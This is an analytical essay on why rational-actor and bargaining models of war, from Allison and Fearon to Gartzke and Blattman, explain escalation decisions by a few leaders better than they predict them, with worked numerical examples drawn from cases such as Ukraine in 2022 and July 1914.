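# Predicting escalation by a few key decision-makers: the limits of rational-actor models

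## What the rational-actor model assumes

A rational-actor model assumes that a decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, given their aims and beliefs. Economists developed such models for firms and consumers, and political scientists use them to explain why governments arm, threaten, attack or back down. Predicting decisions with these models is harder than explaining them, especially when the decision is whether to escalate. Escalation is a deliberate step that raises the stakes or danger of a contest, such as an invasion or a faster and less cautious technology race. The decision to escalate may rest with very few people. Vladimir Putin and a handful of confidants decided on the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the heads of a few companies decide how fast to build powerful AI systems and when to release them. How well an outsider can forecast such decisions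 depends on how much the outsider must know before the model can produce any prediction.

### Aims, beliefs and a rule for choosing

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), lists what foreign-policy analysts assume when they use the model. The actor has goals, sees several alternatives, expects certain consequences from each, and chooses the alternative whose consequences best serve those goals. Analysts usually also assume that the actor is the nation, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what will follow. They therefore treat the actions of ministries, generals and legislators as the choices of a single actor. Economists simplify in the same way when they treat a firm as one actor whose utility is its profit.

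Consequences are uncertain, so the rule needs a way to weigh them. A utility is a number for how much the actor wants an outcome. In *Human Nature in Politics*, the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon (1985) defined the expected utility of an option as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the actor chooses that option. The probabilities are usually the actor's own estimates, which may differ from other people's.

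Suppose a leader is considering whether to seize a disputed province. Leaving things as they are counts as 0. The leader values victory at 60 and defeat at −40, and the war costs 20 whichever way it goes, so a won war is worth 40 and a lost one −60. If *p* is the leader's estimate of the chance of winning, then:

expected utility of attacking = 40*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 60

Attacking beats the status quo whenever *p* is above 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of victory at 70% expects a gain of 10 and attacks, while one who puts it at 50% expects a loss of 10 and does not.

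An outside analyst who has all the values right but thinks the chance of victory is 50%, and assumes the leader agrees, will forecast peace. The leader, who puts the chance at 70%, invades. Misjudging the leader's other numbers can lead to the same mistake. A leader may agree that the chance is 50% but feel only a quarter of the war's cost, because other people die in it and pay for it. The cost then falls from 20 to 5, a won war is worth 55 and a lost one −45, and the expected value of attacking is +5. Or the leader may feel the full cost but put a value of 15 on having fought at all, for honour or a place in history, which gives the same figures. All three leaders invade for different reasons, so an observer can explain the invasion afterwards in any of these three ways, and the model will fit.

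### Thin and thick rationality

The example gives an answer only because somebody filled in the numbers, which expected-utility theory does not supply. As Simon pointed out, the theory assumes nothing about the actor's goals beyond a consistent ordering of preferences. It also assumes nothing about how the actor arrives at probabilities. This is rationality in the thin sense, the consistent pursuit of any aim. Rationality in the thick sense also assumes particular aims, such as wealth, power, security or survival. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, two critics of rational-choice theory in political science, used these labels in a passage that Johnson (1996) discusses. Their example of a thin result, one that holds whatever people's tastes are, was Arrow's impossibility theorem, a proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.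 They thought such results were rare.

Thin rationality rules out very little. A leader who wants glory above everything and attacks a stronger neighbour is consistent, and so is a leader who wants a quiet life and does nothing. To predict that a leader will not attack, a forecaster has to specify the leader's aims and beliefs in advance, which means using the thick sense of rationality. Allison did draw one general proposition from the model, that adding to an option's drawbacks makes an actor less likely to choose it. This is useful for designing deterrents, but it gives only the direction of the change in probability, and it holds only while the actor's aims and beliefs stay the same. A forecaster cannot use it to determine which side of the 0.6 line a particular leader is on.

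Simon thought that predictions in political science depended mostly on these added assumptions, and he used Duverger's Law, the observation that plurality elections tend to produce two-party competition, as an example. The rational-choice explanation is that voters desert candidates who cannot win. Simon noted that this follows only if voters want the best candidate who can get elected, believe that one vote may decide the election, feel confident about who is ahead, and attach no great value to showing support for their favourite. A voter who does value showing support will back a hopeless candidate and be just as rational. Simon complained that economists in particular tended to choose such assumptions because they seemed plausible, without studying how people behave. He wrote that measuring a real person's utilities and probabilities was infeasible in practice, and that experimenters who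 had tried generally found that their subjects had no consistent ones.

Thick assumptions at least produce predictions that can fail, and some have. Simon described an experiment with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. In this version, players could leave the game. Self-interested cooperators should have left more often than betrayers, since they were being exploited, but they did not. *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything* gives the best-known case, which is voting. An egoist has no reason to vote, since one ballot almost never changes a result, yet millions of people do. A modeller can rescue the theory by adding a taste for voting to the voter's aims, but the theory is then closer to the thin sense and no longer predicts who will vote.

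The rational-actor model is much better at explaining actions than at predicting them. According to Allison, analysts reason backwards, assuming that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that the action served. He cited Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union who tried to explain why Moscow put missiles in Cuba in 1962. They tested each possible Soviet aim against the details. They rejected the idea that Moscow was merely probing American intentions, because a probe did not require the more expensive and more visible intermediate-range missiles that the Soviets were also installing. This reasoning is good, but its main evidence is the action itself, which has not yet happened when a forecaster tries to predict it.

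The thick assumption that states aim to survive can be defended without evidence about what any particular leader wants. Milton Friedman argued that firms in a competitive market will behave as if they were maximising profit, because those that don't go bankrupt. Kenneth Waltz applied the argument to states, which have no government above them and do not survive if they neglect their security. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, accepts this reasoning for periods of severe competition, such as the century after 1450, when improved cannon made castles vulnerable and larger centralised states absorbed many smaller ones. But the deaths of states come in clusters, and Davis expects the psychology of individual leaders to matter more when survival is not at stake. Even in the harsh periods, selection works on many states over many rounds, so it is weak evidence about what one leader of a large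 and secure state will do next month.

### Credible theories and deliberation

Mearsheimer and Rosato, political scientists at Chicago and Notre Dame, would drop expected utility altogether. According to Gluck's *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), they object that nobody can determine the probabilities of outcomes in international politics. In their book *How States Think* (extract in UnHerd, 2023), they define rational policymakers as those who rely on a credible theory of how international politics works, meaning a logical explanation with realistic assumptions and substantial evidence behind it. A state is rational if its leaders also settle policy through deliberation, with "robust and uninhibited debate". Mearsheimer and Rosato are surely right that the outcome is irrelevant to whether a decision was rational, since sound reasoning can still lead to defeat.

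The two authors judge Putin's 2022 decision to invade Ukraine rational by this standard. They argue that he and his advisers followed balance-of-power theory and saw a Ukraine tied to the West as a threat to Russia's existence. As evidence of deliberation, they cite a 2008 memorandum in which William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, described opposition to Ukrainian membership of NATO across the Russian elite, and a statement by Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov that Russia's decision-making mechanism "was fully employed". They concede that Putin relied on a few like-minded confidants for the final choice. They judge the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 irrational because, in their view, it rested on theories that were not credible and its proponents reached the decision without real deliberation. They regard Iraq as an exception and hold that most states are rational most of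 the time.

Reviewers found this test too easy to pass. Gluck doubts that using a theory to weigh evidence differs much from estimating probabilities. He also calls the claim of routine rationality unfalsifiable, because the case studies are too brief to exclude other explanations. On Ukraine, he argues that a fifteen-year-old memorandum and a foreign minister's word are weak evidence of a debate, given reports that many senior officials knew nothing of the plan in the preceding weeks. The definition also counts agreement among people who held the same views from the start as deliberation, so a leader who surrounds himself with like-minded people has a fair chance of passing.

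The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023) notes that Stalin, at the height of his power, deliberated mainly in his own head, with the help of briefings. Roberts asks whether this made Stalin's foreign policy less rational than that of Brezhnev, who consulted the Politburo. He also observes that the advocates of the Iraq war, who shut down discussion, used tactics that are quite normal when officials fight over a decision. The Stalin example shows that the deliberation test is hard to apply when one person decides, because outsiders cannot observe deliberation in that person's head.

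Mearsheimer and Rosato believe that only rational states can be understood or predicted. But their definition of rationality is of little use to a forecaster. The theories they consider credible include realism, which holds that states compete for power in order to survive, and liberalism, which holds that states can gain by cooperating through institutions. The two often recommend opposite policies. Russian leaders who had interpreted the same threat in the same way, debated it freely and chosen to wait would also have met the definition.

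### One actor or many

All of this still treats the state as a single actor. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein wrote, in a line that Davis quotes, that "states cannot think" and only their leaders can. The classic challenge to the single-actor assumption is Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. He chose the case because it seemed to fit the assumption so well, since a small group of men made the decisions in secret, under the threat of nuclear war.

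In the standard account, which Allison called Model I, President Kennedy's advisers considered six courses of action, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and chose a naval blockade because it showed resolve, used American strength at sea and left the next step to Khrushchev. Model II replaces the nation as a single decision-maker with large organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can disturb these routines but not really control them, and the routines limit what a president can order. In Model III, the result comes from bargaining among officials with different jobs and worries.

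In Allison's Model III account, Kennedy at first wanted a clean air strike on the missile sites. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour the blockade, and his brother Robert argued that a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. The Air Force said it could not confine a strike to the missiles with high confidence, but civilian experts re-examined this in the second week and concluded that it could. Allison thought the United States might have bombed Cuba if any one of several such factors had been missing, which an analyst could not have calculated from even a perfect list of American interests.

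Scholars have also criticized Allison's models. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the revised edition of Allison's later book still did not explain the crisis. Models II and III also require far more information than Model I. Allison admitted that documents rarely preserve the bargaining and that participants' memories fade, and a forecaster studying a closed government will usually have neither the documents nor the participants' accounts.

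His warning about deterrence still holds despite these criticisms. Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack on Pearl Harbor, predicted victories for six months to a year and had no confidence in the outcome of a longer war, but Japan attacked anyway. Allison counted this among history's national suicides, while Mearsheimer and Rosato list Japan's decisions before Pearl Harbor among the rational ones. The attack can be classified either way in hindsight, but neither classification would have helped Washington predict in 1941 whether Japan would attack.

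### Five places where the model can fail

Christopher Blattman, an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago, offers a more practical way to sort the difficulties. He starts from the core idea of the bargaining model, that war is so ruinous that two enemies can almost always find a settlement they both prefer. He told 80,000 Hours that he had therefore predicted no invasion of Ukraine, as "always the best bet", and had been wrong. When war does come, something must outweigh the ruin, and he groups the possible reasons under five headings, listed in the interview summary as unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions.

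Each heading corresponds to something the forecaster had to fill in. Unchecked leaders bear little of a war's damage, like the leader in the example who felt a quarter of it. Intangible incentives are aims such as glory, revenge or ideology, and Blattman includes both Putin's nationalism and the Ukrainians' refusal to give up their sovereignty. Uncertainty and misperception both concern beliefs. Under uncertainty, a leader can judge the odds without bias, gamble and lose. In 2022, for example, nobody knew for certain how hard Ukraine would fight or how united the West would be. Misperception, as Blattman explained to Thought Economics, means getting the odds wrong in a biased way, through overconfidence or contempt for the enemy. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later, for instance because it is growing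 stronger. Blattman does not think this caused the invasion of Ukraine, but he suggests in his Modern War Institute article, *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, that Ukraine's new drones and missiles and its drift towards Europe may help explain the timing.

Of the five explanations for war, only misperception requires a leader to reason badly. A perfectly rational leader can choose war for any of the other four, so a forecaster who establishes that a leader is rational has ruled out very little. Finding that one of the five applies is not enough to predict war either. Blattman argues that analysts study wars and overlook the crises that ended quietly, where bumbling leaders and old hatreds were just as common. European statesmen avoided a general war over a stand-off in Sudan in 1898 and Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908, but failed to avoid one in 1914.

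Blattman singles out the concentration of power in one person as a condition that aggravates all five. An unchecked ruler can act on private obsessions, tends not to hear unwelcome information, is harder for others to read, and has trouble making credible promises. Blattman calls Putin's twenty-year accumulation of power the root cause of the war in Ukraine.

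## Why rational leaders can fight, and why the theory cannot say when

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved mathematically that, under a few checkable assumptions, two rational states can almost always find a settlement they both prefer to war. He then asked how such states could ever end up fighting, and found most existing answers incomplete because they showed only that a leader had expected to gain from war. The leader in the earlier example, who was considering whether to seize a province, compared attacking with leaving things as they were. But a leader strong enough to gain by attacking can usually also gain by threatening to attack and accepting part of the province, with far smaller losses. To explain a war, one has to show why the two sides missed such a deal.

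### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, perhaps a stretch of land, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. Then:

A's expected value from war = *p* − *a*

B's expected value from war = 1 − *p* − *b*

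Let *x* be A's share in a peaceful settlement, so that B gets 1 − *x*. A prefers the settlement to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better than war for both sides. These splits make up the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever that total is greater than zero.

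With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = *b* = 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Fighting would destroy the remaining 0.2, so both sides do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A starts with only 0.3, it expects to gain by attacking, and a simple expected-utility calculation would predict war. But B would rather give A a little over 0.5 and keep almost half the prize than fight for an expected 0.3.

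If A were stronger, with *p* at 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) conclude more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

Fearon's proof depends on three assumptions. First, both sides know that there is a true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Second, neither leader likes gambling for its own sake. Third, the prize can be divided, or one side can compensate the other with money or with concessions elsewhere. Fearon also treated each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its wars, but many leaders do not bear those costs themselves.

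### Secrets and bluffs

The calculation changes when one side has private information, which is knowledge about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other side lacks. Suppose B knows its own cost of war, but A knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. Both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1. A makes a single demand *x*, and B either accepts it or fights.

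B's expected value from war is 0.4 − *b*. B fights if its share of the settlement, 1 − *x*, is smaller than that, which happens when *b* is less than *x* − 0.6. For any demand between 0.6 and 1, then:

probability of war = (*x* − 0.6) / 0.4

A gets an expected 0.5 if B fights and *x* if B accepts, so A's expected utility from making the demand is:

U(*x*) = 0.5 × (*x* − 0.6) / 0.4 + *x* × (1 − *x*) / 0.4 = (1.5*x* − *x*² − 0.3) / 0.4

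This is highest at *x* = 0.75, where its slope, (1.5 − 2*x*) / 0.4, is zero. The probability of war at that demand is 0.15 / 0.4, or 0.375.

A could have avoided all risk of war by demanding 0.6, which any B would accept. But A expects about 0.656 from demanding 0.75, even after allowing for the wars. So a rational leader who dislikes the costs of war still accepts a 37.5% chance of one, because the most likely result of the higher demand is a better deal. If B's cost is 0.1, as in the first example, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, so A's demand exceeds it and leads to a war that a demand of 0.65 would have prevented. If B's cost is 0.2, B accepts 0.75.

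An outside observer who knows everything A knows can work out A's demand and the 37.5% risk of war, but not whether B will fight, because that depends on B's cost, which only B knows. The observer's best guess is peace, which will be wrong three times in eight. Real observers also have to guess A's costs and A's beliefs about B. For example, if A thought B's cost could be no higher than 0.2, A would demand 0.65 and expect a 25% risk of war.

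Ignorance alone does not explain the war, however, because A could ask B whether it would fight. Fearon argued that B has an incentive to lie. If claiming to have low costs of war made A demand less, B would make that claim whatever its real costs, and A would learn nothing. Fearon showed that when B can announce anything without penalty, and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand as it would have without the announcement, and the risk of war stays the same.

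B can be more convincing if the announcement involves sacrifice or risk. States build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, send soldiers abroad, or make public commitments that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. Such a signal is informative only if the sacrifice or risk would deter a less determined state from sending it. Actions that create a real danger of war meet this condition very well, so leaders may bring war closer by trying to show their resolve.

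Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking London directly what Britain would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

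States can also have secrets about their strength. If A thinks it will win with probability *p* and B thinks it will win with probability *r*, the two estimates may add up to more than 1. If the excess is larger than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in the example, no split satisfies both sides. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how good its own untested army was. It could not share this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

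Fearon admitted that nobody had worked out the theory of this kind of concealment. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2018) argues that strong states as well as weak ones may hide what they know, because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong military strategy. A strong state prefers to look ordinary when this would gain it more on the battlefield than revealing its strength would gain it in bargaining. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that start with no secrets about their military strength choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably. More spying would therefore not necessarily remove private information, because the targets can respond.

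There is better evidence for private information about resolve than about strength. If private information about strength were often important, leaders would become less confident of winning when an opponent unexpectedly stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He also followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational people with the same information must reach the same estimate. By this definition, generals who study the same facts and disagree because war is complicated are not fully rational. Fearon accepted that such disagreements might matter more than military secrets.

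### Promises that a stronger state would break

Two sides can also fight when neither has any secrets, because one cannot trust the other to keep a deal. This is the commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation for war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought that scholars had neglected it in favour of private information. In the standard models of private information, a state that knew exactly what its enemy wanted would always rather make the necessary concession than fight. Powell found this a strange way to read the 1930s. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims. Learning more about those aims made war more likely, and by late August 1939, when Britain was much surer of them, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Long civil wars are also hard to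 attribute to secrets. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters had a good idea of each other's strength and determination.

The central case is a shift in power. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, and a war would permanently cut that by a fifth. B would win a war today with a probability of 60%, so B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year by fighting. But A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning will rise from 40% today to 70% next year. A can then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from war and will not settle for less, which leaves B with at most 0.44. A can offer B the whole prize this year, but if B cares enough about the long run, B will still attack now, because one very good year does not make up for getting 0.44 instead of 0.48 every year after.

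A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, which is more than either could expect from fighting today (0.48 for B and 0.32 for A). But B knows that A could get 0.56 next year and would break the agreement. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60%, A could later demand at most 0.48, leaving B with 0.52 and no reason to attack. B has a reason to attack only if A's chance will rise above 65%, which is 25 percentage points higher than today.

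Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the prize minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.2, and the value that A could secure by fighting rises by 0.24, which is more than the surplus. The speed of the shift also matters. If A took decades to overtake B, it could first give B most of the prize for many years, and that might be enough to keep B from fighting.

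In this account the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack by its rival. Fearon applied this to German and Austrian fears of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and its strength would have let it ignore any earlier promise of restraint there.

Powell showed that the same condition covers two other situations that Fearon had treated separately. When there is a large advantage in striking first, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the opportunity to strike, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The other situation arises when states dispute a source of military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give up tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to extract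 more. In the model, such a dispute leads to war only if a single concession greatly increases the enemy's chances, as the loss of a mountain pass might, and not if a series of concessions each weakens the state slightly. In the example, the increase would again have to be about 25 points.

He added a case in which power need not shift. A state that can deter its enemy may still have to pay for deterrence every year, and a war that removed the threat would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government would then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

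Scholars disagree about whether indivisible stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, are a separate cause of war. Fearon accepted the logic but thought it rarely mattered, because states can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Ron Hassner, whose work Powell discusses, believes that people often do see sacred places as indivisible and that this makes disputes over them harder to settle. Powell replied that indivisibility cannot by itself explain the fighting. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war for an indivisible prize, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the costs of the war. In the first example, A would then expect 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem.

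Outsiders can often see a shift in power coming, so commitment problems look more useful to a forecaster than private information does. But the forecaster would still have to know whether the leader expects a shift of 20 points or 30, and how much the leader cares about the distant future. In 1914, the growth of Russian power also didn't lead German leaders simply to choose war. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. In Fearon's view, their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk war, and private information then did much to bring it about.

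### War in the error term

In a statistical model, the error term is the part of an outcome that the model's variables leave unexplained. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that if private information causes war, then the outbreak of war belongs in the error term, and no improvement in data or theory will let a model explain it.

If a visible fact, such as mountainous terrain, makes B more willing to fight, a rational A will see it too and demand less. The terrain then changes the terms of the settlement but does not cause a war. Facts that A cannot see have no influence on its demand, so war breaks out only when B turns out to be tougher than A's best estimate. A's mistakes cannot lean consistently in one direction, because a rational leader would notice and correct them. Gartzke compared the leader to an archer who has allowed for every steady influence on the arrow and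 still misses a little, in a different way each time. He also compared war to changes in share prices, which already reflect what investors know and so move only on unexpected news.

He concluded that researchers might become good at anticipating crises but would probably predict which ones would become wars little better than chance. Crises that met Fearon's conditions should end in war about half the time. This made individual cases nearly useless for testing the theory, because the same conditions should lead to war in one crisis and peace in another. He recommended using large samples that included crises that ended peacefully.

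Gartzke doubted that commitment problems solved this difficulty. If B attacks because it cannot trust a stronger A, he asked, why does the war ever stop before one side is unable to continue? Either some settlement resolves the problem, in which case two sides with full information could have agreed on it before the war, or none does and they must fight to the finish. He thought wars fought to the finish would be so destructive that leaders would avoid them except in extreme situations. He asserted this with some support from civil wars, but the historian A. J. P. Taylor had claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Powell's examples, the Second World War and civil wars lasting many years, fit the prediction that such wars are long and bitter, but they do not show that such wars are rare.

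Gartzke supported the main argument with a numerical proof, but the proof was wrong. In it, A and B divide $100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war costs A $20. B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to *C*, where *C* is at most $50. Gartzke assumed that A would demand $50 + *C*/2, which would leave a B with average costs indifferent between accepting and fighting. Half of the possible Bs have below-average costs and would fight, which is how he got a 50% chance of war.

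Four years later he and a colleague published a correction. As Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, explained, the original calculation ignored the fact that A has to pay for a war if it demands too much. A should therefore ask for less than the average B would concede. They wrote out A's expected utility and found where its slope was zero, as in the example above, and obtained:

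best demand = 40 + *C*/2

probability of war = 1/2 − 10/*C*

The demand is $10 lower than Gartzke had claimed. If *C* is $50, the highest value he allowed, the risk of war is 30%. If *C* is $40, the risk is 25%, and if *C* is $20 or less, A demands exactly $50 and there is no war. In the earlier example, the shortcut would have led A to a similar mistake, demanding 0.8 and facing a 50% risk. A's expected utility would have been 0.65, slightly less than the 0.656 it gets from demanding 0.75.

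The correction ruled out the test Gartzke had proposed, which was to collect crises that met the conditions for war and check whether about half of them ended in war. The proportion the theory predicts depends on how much war would cost the state making the demand and on how the possible costs of its opponents are distributed. Researchers cannot measure either well enough to calculate that proportion. Even a simple prediction, such as that states with higher costs of war should fight less, is hard to test, because those states may also face different kinds of opponents. Coletta and Gartzke concluded that direct statistical tests did not have the advantages the 1999 article had claimed for them.

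### Dangerous disputes and single decisions

Coletta and Gartzke's correction has another consequence, which they did not draw and which is more encouraging for forecasters. The risk of war in the model depends on what war would cost A, even though both sides know that cost. By Gartzke's reasoning, the bargain should fully account for this public fact and leave the risk unchanged. But a higher cost makes A's demand more cautious, which lowers the risk. In the example with the prize worth 1, the risk is 50% if war costs A nothing, 37.5% if it costs 0.1, 25% if it costs 0.2, and zero if it costs 0.4 or more. If A's leader felt only a quarter of the original cost of 0.1, the risk would be about 47%. A's chance of winning does not affect the risk, as long as A's best demand is for less than the whole prize.

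Imagine 100 crises. In fifty, the challenger loses nothing by fighting, and the risk of war is 50%. In the other fifty, the challenger loses 0.3 by fighting, and the risk is 12.5%. We would expect about 31 wars, 25 of them in the first group. A forecaster who could tell the groups apart would know which one was likely to produce four-fifths of the wars, but could do no better than a coin toss at predicting which crises in that group would lead to war.

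Gartzke allowed for much of this. He thought researchers could identify the pairs of states that have no reason or no means to fight, which are the large majority, and could also find differences among the rest. For example, states that can credibly communicate their resolve without fighting should go to war less often, which is how some scholars explain the peace between democracies. Fearon conceded that private information and the lack of any authority to enforce agreements are constant features of international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. But he thought models built on them could identify the variables that do, such as the size of a shift in power relative to the costs of war.

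A theory that explains escalation may not help predict it, and one prominent claim that theory improves forecasts has not held up. The political scientists Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported that their theory-based model predicted the outbreak of civil wars better than several alternatives with no theory behind them. Morgan and Ward, in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found mistakes in the research and showed that the result depended on smoothing the curves used to score accuracy. With the standard curves, several of the alternatives did better. This evidence concerns civil wars, not bargaining between two leaders.

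Since 2022, scholars have used both of the bargaining model's main mechanisms to explain the invasion of Ukraine. In one explanation, the Kremlin did not know how unprepared its own army was or how determined Ukraine would be, so it demanded more than Ukraine would concede. In the other, an expected shift in power made fighting early look better than negotiating later. Rosa and Benati (2025), in *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*, reject the simple explanation that Putin wanted a war, arguing that a war requires at least two sides determined to stop negotiating. A forecaster in January 2022 would have needed to know which mechanism was at work and how strongly.

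Lake and Wan still present the unpredictability of war as an important corollary of private information, arguing that if the countries at risk of fighting cannot know each other's secrets, neither can outside observers. This is a little too strong, because B in the example knows whether it will fight, and an intelligence service that had discovered B's costs could predict a war that A could not. Gartzke allowed for this possibility but doubted that researchers would often learn what governments could not.

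Lake and Wan also see doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to bargaining theory. If these doubts are justified, they weaken the theory but could make forecasting easier. Gartzke quotes a remark from Fearon's doctoral thesis that academics can predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders suffer from significant cognitive biases. A rational leader has already corrected any error an outsider could point out, but a leader who regularly underestimates enemies will do so again, and an outsider who has noticed the habit can use it to predict what the leader will do.

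## Motives other than material gain and loss

In the bargaining model, each side wants a larger share of the prize and wants to avoid the losses of war. Leaders also fight for status, honour, revenge, an ideology or a sacred value (something they refuse to trade for material goods). These non-material motives are aims that a leader pursues for their own sake. Blattman, who counts them among his five reasons for war, told UChicago News that a leader who seeks glory will accept the losses of war because he gets "something ethereal that makes it worth the price". A modeller who can put a number on that benefit can keep the rest of the theory unchanged.

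### Adding terms to a leader's utility

Take the example in which A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so a peaceful split has 0.2 to spare. Suppose A's leader also gains *h* from having fought, whatever the result. Then:

A's expected value from war = *p* − *a* + *h*

width of the bargaining range = *a* + *b* − *h*

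If *h* is 0.25, A will accept no less than 0.75 and B no less than 0.3, so no split satisfies both. The two sides fight even though neither has private information and each could trust the other to keep a deal.

Modeling other motives requires different kinds of terms. If A's leader is vengeful, part of B's losses in war counts as a benefit to A. Status depends on rank, so one state can rise only if another falls, and a settlement cannot improve the status of both. A leader with an ideological aim may care who governs a province and how, but place little value on a share of its revenue.

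Honour can also be treated as something a leader loses by giving in, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2012) does in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*. In the earlier case, where A knows only that B's cost of war lies between 0 and 0.4, A's best demand was 0.75, with a 37.5% risk of war. Suppose everyone knows that B's leader would lose a further 0.1 in honour by conceding. A's best demand then falls to 0.70, which is only half the reduction needed to keep the risk of war at 37.5%, so the risk rises to 50%.

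In *A Preference for War*, Trager (2024) argues that seeking popular approval can change the shape of a leader's utility function. Standard models assume that a leader always wants more of the prize and dislikes gambling over it. But people often care a great deal about appearing fair, so a leader who seeks their approval might be content with half when more is on offer, and might fight over an offer of 45% that looks like an insult. Trager thinks that ideas of fairness and the way leaders frame a dispute may matter as much as material factors in explaining why some disputes end in war.

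### The objection that any act can be made to look rational

Each added term makes the theory easier to fit and harder to test. Giving honour a value of 15 was enough to explain why a leader tried to seize a province at even odds, but a value of 5 would have explained staying at home equally well. If analysts choose a term after the decision to match it, as with the voter's taste for voting, the theory can fit any decision.

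Researchers can try to measure a leader's motives independently of the decision they want to explain, using evidence from before it. *The Determinants of War in International Relations* (Lopez and Johnson, 2017) mentions two methods for doing this. Operational code analysis scores a leader's beliefs and preferences by standard criteria, and Leadership Trait Analysis does something similar for personality. Analysts can apply both to speeches and interviews from years before a crisis. But leaders choose their public words for an audience, and analysts still have to convert a score for pride into a number they can compare with the losses from a war.

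An independent measure answers the objection only if the researcher defines it without looking at the outcome and applies it the same way to leaders who fought and leaders who did not. It should also lead to a prediction that a purely material model would not make.

### Standing and revenge in 94 wars

For his book *Why Nations Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined the motives for interstate wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved a great, dominant or rising power. He used historians' accounts and some primary documents to decide who had started each war and why. In *The Past and Future of War*, he reports 107 motives for 94 wars, because some of the states that started wars had more than one motive.

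| Motive | Number | Share of the 107 motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

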